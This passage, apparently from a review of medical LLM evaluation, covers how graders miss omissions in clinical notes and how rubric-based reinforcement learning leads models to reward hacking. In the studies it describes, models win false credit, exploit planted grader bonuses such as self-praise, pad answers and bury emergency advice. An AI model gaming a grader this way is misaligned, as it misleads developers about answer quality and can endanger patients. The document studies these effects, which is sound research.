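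The choice of grader can also change how many omissions are reflected in a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a grader from the Doubao family on answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B. On about a quarter of the consensus criteria, the Doubao grader passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. That share rose to nearly half after Qwen3-4B was trained on rubric scores.

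### Asking whether anything is missing

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied graders that had no criterion for the missing item. The study used notes of medical consultations, which clinics increasingly draft with AI tools. A common safeguard is to have a second model check the draft against the transcript and flag any problems.

For this test, the researchers needed notes with a known gap. They couldn't treat clinicians' own notes as complete, because all 98 they checked differed materially from the transcript, averaging about 11 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7 in another. So they listed the facts in each transcript, repaired the note until it contained the listed facts, and then made flawed copies. The main test set has 293 copies with one fact removed, 202 with one fact added or altered, and 112 intact notes.

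The researchers tried eight versions of the grader. They told four to check only whether the transcript supported the note, and the other four to also check whether anything important was missing. The versions also differed in whether they returned a verdict or a score, and in whether they were run once or eight times. The researchers measured how often each version rated the flawed copy below the intact note, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The four told to look for missing information did little better on omissions than the rest, at 0.54 to 0.63.

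In practice, a grader sees one note and has no intact copy to compare it with. The two versions that flagged the most omissions did so in 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged about 32% of the intact notes. Asking about missing information made the grader flag more notes of both kinds without making it much better at telling them apart.

Other wordings, repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the prompt didn't produce a usable detector under the same settings. Two of the eight versions showed the same gap between added and missing facts when a Gemini model did the grading. On a subset of the notes, more reasoning before the answer raised one version's result for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but results for added and altered facts improved too, so the gap remained.

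Fox and colleagues think graders have trouble finding omissions for the same reason fact-checking does, which is that the note contains no statement to check. To find an omission, the grader has to compare the whole consultation with the whole note.

### Listing the facts first

Splitting the open question into a series of narrow ones improved detection. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and rates the rest by severity. The grader then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

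An automatic search for better prompts had independently found the same procedure, carried out within a single prompt. This worked once the model could reason at sufficient length. The table compares the two methods on the main test set.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | Critical omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% |
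| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% |

Both methods missed most of the omissions. A clinician can check the pipeline's flags quickly because each one identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a low score.

A further experiment, on the smaller set of notes, separated the effect of having the list from the effect of ruling on each item. An ordinary grader that gave one overall score reached 0.57 for omissions. It reached 0.63 with the pipeline's list of facts in its prompt, and a pipeline that ruled on every fact separately reached 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from the separate rulings. A grader that gives only an overall score can overlook a missing item even when it has the list.

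The list also has to contain the right facts. One method checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of which a normal note would leave out, and flagged nearly 99% of the intact notes. When the researchers let their own pipeline flag moderately important facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the omissions but also flagged 36% of the intact notes. A medical rubric with many optional items likewise produces false alarms.

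Checking for listed facts is a poor way to find errors of commission, because a note can include every listed fact and still contain an invented one. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by the share of listed facts they contained, the pipeline reached only 0.66 for added or altered facts, worse than all eight ordinary graders. Completeness criteria have the same weakness, so a rubric needs other criteria to catch harmful additions.

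The evidence from physicians is limited. One physician, who co-wrote the paper, judged ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary grader disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time without knowing which system had given which verdict. The researchers didn't measure how many of the planted omissions physicians would find. They cite an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. That experiment used different material, so it doesn't show whether the physicians were better or worse than the pipeline.

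Results also changed on real notes from commercial products. At the original settings, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no problem. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes have many small omissions instead of one planted omission, so some of these false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers reset the cut-off on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

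### Deciding which facts matter

A hospital stay produces far more text than a single consultation, and a good summary leaves most of it out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for omissions by judging separately whether a sentence in the record belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it.

The first judgment relies on a model trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences clinicians had used in their own summaries. For a new admission, the method takes the 100 sentences that this model ranks highest, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Any sentence it doesn't cover counts as a possible omission.

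For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and the ten from a comparison method in which a language model judged each sentence's importance. They didn't know which method had produced each candidate. Counting the candidates that at least one clinician confirmed, OmitEHR found an average of 5.64 omissions per summary and the comparison method found 3.32. Both methods used the same model to check whether the summary covered a sentence, so the difference came from how they chose which sentences mattered. A physician makes the same choice when writing a rubric, and here past clinicians' choices were a better guide to it than a language model's opinion.

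The review doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians judged only the candidates that the methods had found. For more than four in ten OmitEHR candidates, neither clinician confirmed an omission. Each candidate also came with a short explanation of its context, written by a language model, and these explanations may have made some candidates look more important than they were. OmitEHR is built on past practice, so like the rubrics in *CLR-voyance*, it may miss what clinicians habitually forget.

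Even the second judgment was less clear-cut than it sounds. Two clinicians sorted 300 sentences by whether a clinician's summary stated them directly, reflected them indirectly or left them out. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-mini's agreement was 0.45 with one clinician and 0.41 with the other. Much of the difficulty probably lies in the indirect category, where the summary implies a fact or gives only part of it. Rubric graders also tend to give false credit in such cases.

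### From notes to medical advice

A model can use a note's source document to list what the note might need to contain. Advice has no such source. The woman with the swollen calf doesn't mention an ultrasound or a same-day appointment in her message, so the grader has to supply both from medical knowledge. An open search for omissions should therefore be at least as hard in advice as in notes.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, asked several models to list any missing information that could make answers to simulated mental health questions harmful. The models had no rubric or source document. The number of omissions reported depended on the grading model, and without a standard list, nobody could tell which count was closest to the truth.

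The same models also had trouble checking for a named item. When asked whether an answer suggested seeking medical care, Llama3-ChatQA and OLMo-2 agreed on only 16% of the answers, mainly because the Llama model answered "yes" almost every time. These small models are far weaker than today's usual graders, so the figure is weak evidence about current benchmarks. But a stronger model asked an open question about omissions would still need some standard for what the answer should contain.

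HealthBench's grader usually has a specific criterion to check, so the detection rates from clinical notes can't be used to estimate how many omissions it misses. Of the findings from those notes, the advantage of judging each item on a list separately seems most likely to apply to rubrics. A rubric has the same structure as the pipeline that Fox and colleagues built, except that a physician makes the list. Their results therefore support narrow completeness criteria over broad ones, which leave the grader to work out what is missing.

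A narrow criterion can still miss an omission when the item appears in the wrong place. In some of the altered notes, a fact was missing from the section where a reader would look for it but remained elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Similarly, a grader that checks only whether medical advice mentions emergency care will give full credit even if the referral comes in the last paragraph. The haemophilia rubric in HealthBench avoids this by also specifying where the advice must appear.

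## What models learn when the rubric score is the reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, developers use a model's rubric score as its training reward. This can fix omissions, because an answer that includes a needed step earns a higher reward than one without it. False credit from the grader inflates a benchmark score, but in training it also makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the credit. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without giving better answers.

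### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning works most easily in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Medical advice has no such check, so developers use a grader and a rubric instead. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues used, one round of training has four steps:

1. The model receives a medical question without the rubric and writes 16 answers. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
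2. The grader reads each answer alongside the rubric and rules on every criterion.
3. A program turns the rulings into a reward between 0 and 1, which is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.
4. The program compares each reward with the average of the 16 and adjusts the model, so that the wording of above-average answers becomes more likely and the wording of below-average answers less likely. A small penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

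The calf example shows how this can correct an omission. Suppose the model writes four answers. Answer A never tells the woman to have her leg examined today and scores 20 of the 30 points. The other three do tell her and lose points only for smaller gaps, so they score 30, 27 and 25. The average is 25.5, so the update makes answers like A less likely. After many similar cases, the model should advise prompt examination more often.

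The update depends on differences between the sampled answers. If none of the four tells her to be examined today, all four lose the same 10 points, and the update does nothing to correct the omission. This kind of training can reinforce a step the model already includes in some answers, but it has trouble teaching a new one.

Training also reinforces the grader's mistakes. If the grader credits answer A with the same-day advice because it mentions a clot, answer A earns 30 points, and the model learns that mentioning the clot is enough to earn them.

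### A weak grader and a strong grader

To measure how much such mistakes matter, Mahmoud and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions with RubricHub's rubrics. Only the grader differed. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, had given false credit about twice as often as the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini costs much less to run, which is partly why developers use graders like it.

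Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the training grader credited this time but had not credited at the previous check. Their panel of three stronger models, which played no part in the training, then judged the same criteria. The researchers calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three models rejected.

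| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| New credits that the panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3% at step 200 | 31.9% at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |
| Answer length compared with before training | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

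By the end of training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the items it newly credited were missing from the model's answers, according to the panel. The true share may be higher, because a credit counted as false only if all three panel members rejected it. The share is far above the graders' usual rates of false credit, probably because it covers only rulings that had just changed, and a ruling can change by mistake.

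The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising until the end of training, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress. The panel's score for the same answers rose from 25% to 38% by step 250 and then stopped improving. Scores on HealthBench, which was used only for testing, similarly peaked and then declined. The model finished above its starting point on HealthBench, so training with a weak grader still taught it to include some of what physicians look for.

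Larger models had the same problem. When the weak-grader run was repeated with the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model instead of the 7-billion one, the share of rejected credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but false credit made up a similar share of their gains. The mix of grading mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion, hardly changed during training.

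In another test, the researchers put the rubric into the prompt of the untrained model. Its score from the panel rose from 25% to 75%, about twice the highest score it reached in training with the weak grader. This suggests that the model could write much of the missing content when told that the answer needed it. But the comparison overstates the model's ability, because many of these criteria state a medical fact in full, and the model only had to repeat it.

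Using the same idea, the researchers measured the probability that the model, without seeing the rubric, assigned to answers it had written with the rubric in view. This probability rises as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it as a warning sign for when to stop training, without having three large models regrade everything.

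### How soon a model finds a grader's weakness

Real graders have many weaknesses at once, and nobody has a full list of them, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added their own in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, with an ordinary grader scoring each answer against the rubric. A second grader added 0.5 to the reward whenever the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, kind phrases such as blessings, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They also tested all four on instruction-following tasks.

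In six of the eight runs, the model adopted the feature while its ordinary rubric score fell or stopped rising. In the other two, it never adopted the feature. The researchers think the model produced those features too rarely for the bonus to affect training. This is consistent with the training method, which can only reinforce what appears in the sampled answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which the model began to exploit it | HealthBench score after training |
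|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Kind phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so training with the self-praise bonus made it worse. How soon the model exploited a feature depended on how often that feature appeared in good answers early in training. The model first exploited kind phrases, which were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and took nearly seven times as long to adopt self-praise, which was more common in poor answers.

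Wang and colleagues did not study omissions, and a bonus for self-praise is much cruder than a grader's leniency about a missing referral. Their result still raises concern about completeness criteria. Graders often give false credit to an answer that names the right topic but leaves out the specific advice. Good answers also name the right topic. If the same pattern holds, a model would learn to exploit this weakness early.

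### Better with the rubric, worse without it

GPT-OSS-120B is a strong grader that gives fairly little false credit, but judges usually preferred the answers of the model trained with it only when they had the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three panel models pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from before training and one from after. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

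The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the average change after training for these questions and for a second set from HealthBench.

| Quality | Change on RubricHub questions | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
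| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Rubric training appears to have reduced omissions, since judges who had never seen the rubric also noticed the gain in completeness. But the average answer to the RubricHub questions grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the judges thought the additions did more harm than good.

The judges' instructions may have influenced this verdict, which were to pay special attention to errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. The score for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors. An answer with one or two errors gets 5, and one with three or four gets 3. A fall of 0.85 therefore means roughly one more error per answer, and a longer answer can contain one more error even if each of its statements is as reliable as before. That reliability doesn't help a patient who acts on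 the wrong statement, but judges with other instructions might have valued the added completeness more.

Doctors might also disagree with the judges, as the surgeons and family doctors in *CLR-voyance* disagreed about long answers. Nobody has asked physicians to compare the answers Mahmoud's model gave before and after training.

Two later studies make it less likely that the result was an accident of one training run. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model on the same number of RubricHub's medical questions, but with a different grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model on only 3.1% of the test questions and 7.1% of those from HealthBench. Training had made the answers nearly four times as long. The judge used the same instructions as before, so the study doesn't settle the doubt about those instructions.

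*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports medical training runs with two model sizes and several random seeds. Rubric coverage rose by 5 points, but a measure of appropriateness fell by 28, which the paper attributes to the way the reward adds up points. When judges compared answers without the rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all of them.

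### Why the HealthBench result was milder

The trained model declined much less on HealthBench, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points and safety hardly changed. In the 718 questions without a tie under either kind of judging, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68%, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%.

The model trained only on RubricHub's machine-written rubrics and then answered HealthBench's questions, so this does not show that training on physicians' criteria is safer. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the milder result consistent with HealthBench's better balance between rewarding content and punishing mistakes. That balance could affect judges who used the rubric, but it can't explain why judges without any rubric were also less critical.

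Length is a more likely explanation. The average answer grew by a factor of about 1.7 on HealthBench's questions, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, compared with 2.8 on the RubricHub questions, so the model had less room to add irrelevant or false material. It is unclear why it wrote less. HealthBench consists of conversations, many of them with patients, and the model may have learned to write its longest answers from questions that read more like textbook exercises.

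### More points for adding than for leaving out

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 of RubricHub's criteria into presence-based criteria, which reward something that appears in the answer, and absence-based criteria, which reward the absence of errors or unwanted content. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Criteria that called for specific statements accounted for about half of the total weight, and those that called for lists of items accounted for another 18%. In HealthBench, presence-based criteria carried 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%.

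By these figures, a RubricHub answer that fails every absence-based criterion can recover the lost points by meeting about one more presence-based criterion in ten. With HealthBench's weights, it would need to meet about three more in ten.

The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can foresee what a case needs more easily than all the ways an answer might go wrong. Completeness criteria, almost by definition, check whether an answer includes something, so a rubric that aims to catch omissions will tend to have more criteria that reward content than criteria that penalize errors.

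Training changed the model's answers in the direction expected from the weights. After training, the answers met 42.5% of presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of absence-based criteria, down slightly from 51.6%. They did a little better on criteria that ask for correct statements and worse on those that forbid something. In the training run by Ryu and colleagues, the presence-based share rose by 15.0 percentage points and the absence-based share fell by 3.2.

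Mahmoud and colleagues also followed individual questions through training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria were usually longer (correlation 0.53) and contained more claims in total and more false ones. The proportion of false claims hardly varied with the number of these criteria met, so the extra errors came mainly from the extra claims. The number of absence-based criteria met was unrelated to length.

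Correlations of this kind can't prove that the weights caused the decline. Ryu and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the reward and training again:

| Reward | Share of rubric weight met | Preferred to the untrained model | Length compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 3.7 times |
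| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria made little difference. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the only problem is the ratio between the two kinds of criteria. The absence-based criteria probably didn't cover most of the errors and padding that the model went on to produce, so increasing their weight couldn't help with those problems.

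The third reward doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the mistakes. A grader checks each sentence of the answer for two things, whether it is correct and whether it contributes enough towards the rubric. When several sentences serve the same criterion, they share the credit, so repetition earns little. Precision is the proportion of sentences that pass both checks. The reward combines it with recall, which here means the share of the rubric's weight that the answer meets:

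**reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, eight of which pass, and meets 80% of the rubric. Its reward is 0.80. If the model adds ten more sentences and only one of them is useful, recall might rise to 90%, but precision falls to 9/20, or 45%, and the reward drops to 0.60. Under the standard rubric score, the same padding would have raised the reward from 0.80 to 0.90.

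The much better result with this reward suggests that a large part of the decline occurred because the standard reward didn't penalize extra material. Some of the improvement was inevitable, because the judge's instructions also favored correctness and conciseness. The model trained with the new reward met slightly less of the rubric than the one trained with the standard reward (32.5% against 35.7%), so it left out a few more of the items the rubric listed.

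### When a wrong statement costs no more than silence

A wrong drug dose gets the same "not met" as a missing one under a completeness criterion. Training on the rubric score therefore favours guessing when the model is uncertain of the dose, unless a separate criterion penalises that particular error.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) penalises wrong answers by having the grader choose between correct, missing and wrong, worth 1, 0 and −1 points. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of guessing the dose correctly. With the usual two rulings, guessing scores an average of 0.3 points and leaving the dose out scores 0. With three rulings, guessing scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so it is better to leave the dose out. Guessing then raises the average score only when the model is right more than half the time.

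Someone who needs the dose still doesn't get it, though leaving it out is usually safer than giving a wrong one. Ideally the model would say it is unsure and explain who can confirm the dose, but under the three rulings it is rewarded for that only if the rubric includes a criterion for it.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on 5,166 questions, most of them medical, with rubrics written by three language models. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 6.3% before training to 32.7% with two rulings and 36.4% with three. Both versions had the same penalty for excessive length. Each version was trained only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

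A HealthBench score is also an imperfect test of the change, because it comes from a rubric too. Zhu and colleagues also measured some abilities outside medicine. The share of prompts on which the model followed exact formatting instructions fell from 87% before training to 45% with two rulings and 44% with three. It recovered to 75% when they added direct comparisons between answers that had received equal rewards. So a model can improve sharply on medical rubrics while getting worse at something they seldom test.

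### Rubric training that shortened answers

Training on a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar physician-written criteria from HealthBench's health data tasks, such as turning a set of facts into a clinical note, and condensed them into 29 general criteria. A language model selected the relevant ones for each request, about 11 or 12 on average. The trained model could see these criteria in its prompt, unlike the model in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

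The reward gave 1 point for each desirable criterion met, took away 1 for each undesirable one, and averaged the result. The researchers also trained models on the physicians' original case-specific criteria and on five broad criteria named after HealthBench's axes. The average answer became shorter in each case:

| Training reward | Average length of the final answer |
|---|---|
| No training | 683 tokens |
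| Five broad criteria | 601 tokens |
| Physicians' case-specific criteria | 425 tokens |
| Selected general criteria | 364 tokens |

In one example, a user asked for a clinical note about a child with an ear infection. The untrained Qwen3-32B added examination findings that the user had not reported, such as a bulging eardrum, and scored −25% against the physicians' rubric. After training, it wrote a much shorter note that kept to the reported facts and scored 82%.

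The criteria explain part of this result, since one of the 29 penalises long or repetitive answers and another forbids clinical information that the user didn't report. The task also matters, because a clinical note should contain what the source contains, so most additions are errors, whereas an answer to a worried patient could always mention one more possible cause or test. The untrained model's answers were also probably longer than those of Qwen2.5-7B before training, so it had more to cut. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

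The result for the physicians' own criteria is the most informative for HealthBench. It shows that using physician-written rubrics as the reward can shorten answers, even when many of the criteria are presence-based. The machine-written rubrics in the other experiments may therefore be partly why answers grew longer there, although the same physicians' criteria might lengthen answers to patients' open questions.

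Qwen3-32B, the larger of the two trained models, improved on HealthBench's completeness axis as well as on accuracy, so the shorter answers do not seem to have brought back omissions. The improvement is more convincing because Yang and colleagues tested the model with the physicians' case-specific rubrics instead of the general criteria used for the reward. However, the training reward gave every selected criterion equal weight, so a missed emergency lowered the reward no more than poor formatting did.

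The researchers caution that a short answer can still rely on set phrases and items that a grader can easily detect. They didn't ask judges without a rubric to compare the answers from before and after training, which is how the decline showed up in the other experiments. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the shorter answers were better overall or only better at meeting criteria.

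## How adding up points hides a critical omission

Answer A in the calf example scores 67% even though it leaves out the instruction the woman most needs, which is to have her leg examined today. Suppose answer B has only two sentences, which tell her to have a doctor check the leg for a clot today and to call an ambulance if she has chest pain or becomes short of breath. It leaves out ultrasound, risk factors and follow-up.

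| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises assessment for a clot today | +10 | not met | met |
| Names ultrasound as the test | +7 | met | not met |
| Gives the emergency warning signs | +5 | met | met |
| Asks about risk factors for clots | +5 | met | not met |
| Arranges follow-up | +3 | met | not met |
| Score | 30 | 20/30 = 67% | 15/30 = 50% |

Answer B is safer to follow, because the doctor who examines the leg today can order the scan and ask about risk factors. But Answer A scores higher, because the three items that only A contains are worth 15 points together and the one that only B contains is worth 10. Additive scoring lets points earned on some criteria offset points lost on others, regardless of subject, so less important material can make up for a critical omission.

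### Giving the critical item more weight

The physician could make same-day assessment worth more points, but answer B would overtake answer A only if that criterion were worth more than 15, and HealthBench allows at most 10 per criterion. She could instead bring back the penalty from an earlier version of this rubric, which deducts 8 points if an answer fails to advise same-day assessment. Answer A then drops to 12/30, or 40%, and loses to B. But the more points a rubric gives for less important advice, the more easily an answer can make up for a critical omission. Suppose she also adds three 4-point criteria, on compression stockings, painkillers and exercises for the next flight, and only answer A meets them. A now scores 24/42, or 57%, and B scores 15/42, or 36%.

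*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a check for this weakness. The reviewer picks a requirement essential to the task and calculates the score of an answer that fails only that requirement. In the calf rubric without the penalty, that score is 67%. In a ClinConsensus rubric, where 30 criteria have equal weight, it would be 97% if a single criterion covered the essential step. In HealthBench's haemophilia rubric, which rewards an early call for help and also penalises its absence, it is 5/25, or 20%. Physicians can therefore limit how far other points make up for a critical omission if they keep the rubric short and decide what is critical before writing it.

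Examiners of human clinicians have the same problem. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* contrasts compensatory scoring, in which a good result in one part of an exam offsets a poor one elsewhere, with conjunctive scoring, in which candidates must pass every part. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a conjunctive test for health workers in Nigeria learning to insert hormonal intrauterine devices. The checklist has 62 one-point items, and trainees pass only if they perform all of the critical steps and at least 80% of the others. Under that rule, answer A would fail however many other points it had. Answer B would also fail, because it covers too little, but A would no longer rank above it.

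According to the dental study, compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable than conjunctive scoring, probably because one mistaken mark can decide the whole result under a conjunctive rule. Some researchers still want a similar rule for medical models. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), for example, has a separate error flag that remains even when the total score is high.

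### Which items current models miss

Compensation does most harm if models collect minor points while missing important ones. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) examined this in five difficult cases, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aneurysm at a hospital without vascular surgeons. Practising clinicians wrote the cases, an ideal answer to each, and 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Clinicians also made the final decision on whether an answer met a criterion. The table gives the share of criteria each model met.

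| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The models did much better on trivial criteria than on critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call an inversion of clinical priority. But the models did about as badly on criteria of weight 3 and 4 as on the critical ones, so the contrast is between ten trivial items and nearly everything else. The table doesn't show performance falling steadily as importance rises.

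All three models failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. One case, about a woman with pre-eclampsia, severe asthma and twins, accounts for 33 of them. In the other four cases, all three models failed 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%. The researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, so these rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

Most of the published examples of these misses are inferences the models failed to make, not failures to send a patient to hospital. In one case, a falling blood marker counted against the heart failure diagnosed at admission, and no model used it. In another, no model connected a combination of three drugs to the patient's kidney injury. One miss was about withholding treatment, as the answer should have said that staff shouldn't attempt resuscitation if the patient with the ruptured aneurysm lost cardiac output during the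 transfer. So the study supports the concern that answers can look complete but lack the decisive point, but it isn't evidence that models cover trivia while omitting referrals.

The result also isn't a clear case of compensation. The critical criteria in these rubrics hold about 70% of all the points and the trivial ones about 1%, so points for trivial criteria could offset little of what the models lost on critical ones. Giving all 184 criteria across the five cases equal weight would raise each model's score by only about two percentage points. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) conclude from the result that evaluations that ignore clinical weights fail to detect dangerous omissions, but a weighted total alone would also have hidden the pattern. It became visible because Ismail and colleagues reported critical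 and trivial criteria separately.

### What an edited answer gains or loses

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured how compensation affected an additive reward before training any model on it. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and recorded how the reward changed. The rubrics came from RubricHub, the machine-written collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. In the table, the reward runs from 0 to 100.

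| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy one more criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Reword the answer and keep its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Mention only the topic of an item | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Rewording shouldn't affect the reward, so changes of about a point are probably noise. Deleting the key advice or recommending a dangerous and needless test therefore barely changed the reward. If the effects simply add together, an answer that drops the key advice and names one more item would score about six points higher than the original.

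One of the training rubrics shows how a total score can hide a critical omission. A user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. A response earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident.

Under additive scoring, the average reward a model can expect depends on its chance of meeting each criterion:

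**expected reward = sum of (points × chance of meeting the criterion) ÷ total points**

The formula leaves out penalties and assumes the grader is right. If the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to restate the accident, the expected reward rises by 0.8 points out of 233. The same improvement on the warning signs adds 1.0 point. Restating the accident is trivial, while deciding how urgent the case is takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong. So the reward does little to favour improving the harder item first. The researchers present this as an argument about the reward, not as proof of what a training algorithm will do.

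Compensation doesn't explain the whole result of the edit test, because it can only offset points that an omission loses. With roughly 30 criteria in a rubric, a typical one is worth three or four points out of 100, and the key advice should be worth at least that much. The average loss of 0.9 points suggests that most deletions didn't change any criterion from met to unmet. Either the rubric had no criterion for the advice, or the grader inferred the advice from the rest of the answer, or the original answer had already failed the criterion. Farrow and colleagues similarly found that, with physicians' rubrics, deleting a step left the score unchanged more than half the time.

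### Training on the sum

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions for 300 steps, three times with different random seeds. They tested it on HealthBench using two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each case. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which check, among other things, whether an emergency referral is clear and suits the situation. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and the training used neither.

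Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the fall came early. In repeat runs of the 4B model, appropriateness on a sample of 300 questions fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

In one example, a user writes "My baby has a fever", and the trained model replies with 10,890 characters. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the reply as failing both of the consensus criteria that apply. The first requires any recommendation of care to be urgent enough without being alarmist, and not so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires the reply to ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation.

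A reply can score low on appropriateness without omitting the key advice. Another reply included the advice to call 911, but only after 2,165 characters. A frightened parent might never read that far, so burying the advice can do the same harm as leaving it out. The researchers don't count how often the trained model omitted the key decision altogether, and the rise in coverage suggests that it left out fewer items overall. The evidence that adding up points makes answers worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes critical omissions more common.

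The size of the loss also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. For the same answers, the score fell 28.1 points after training under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 points under GPT-5.6-luna (from 33.7 to 14.4), and 8.2 points under Doubao-lite (from 78.0 to 69.8). Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the grader that set the training reward, so it may also reward what the model learned to do to score well with that grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less well than physicians agree with one another, so it isn't a firm standard either. All three judges gave lower scores after training, but no physician compared the answers, so nobody knows whether doctors would see a small loss or a large one.

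### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The paper's proposed repair, called ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if all its criteria hold:

**reward = points of the groups in which every criterion holds ÷ points of all groups**

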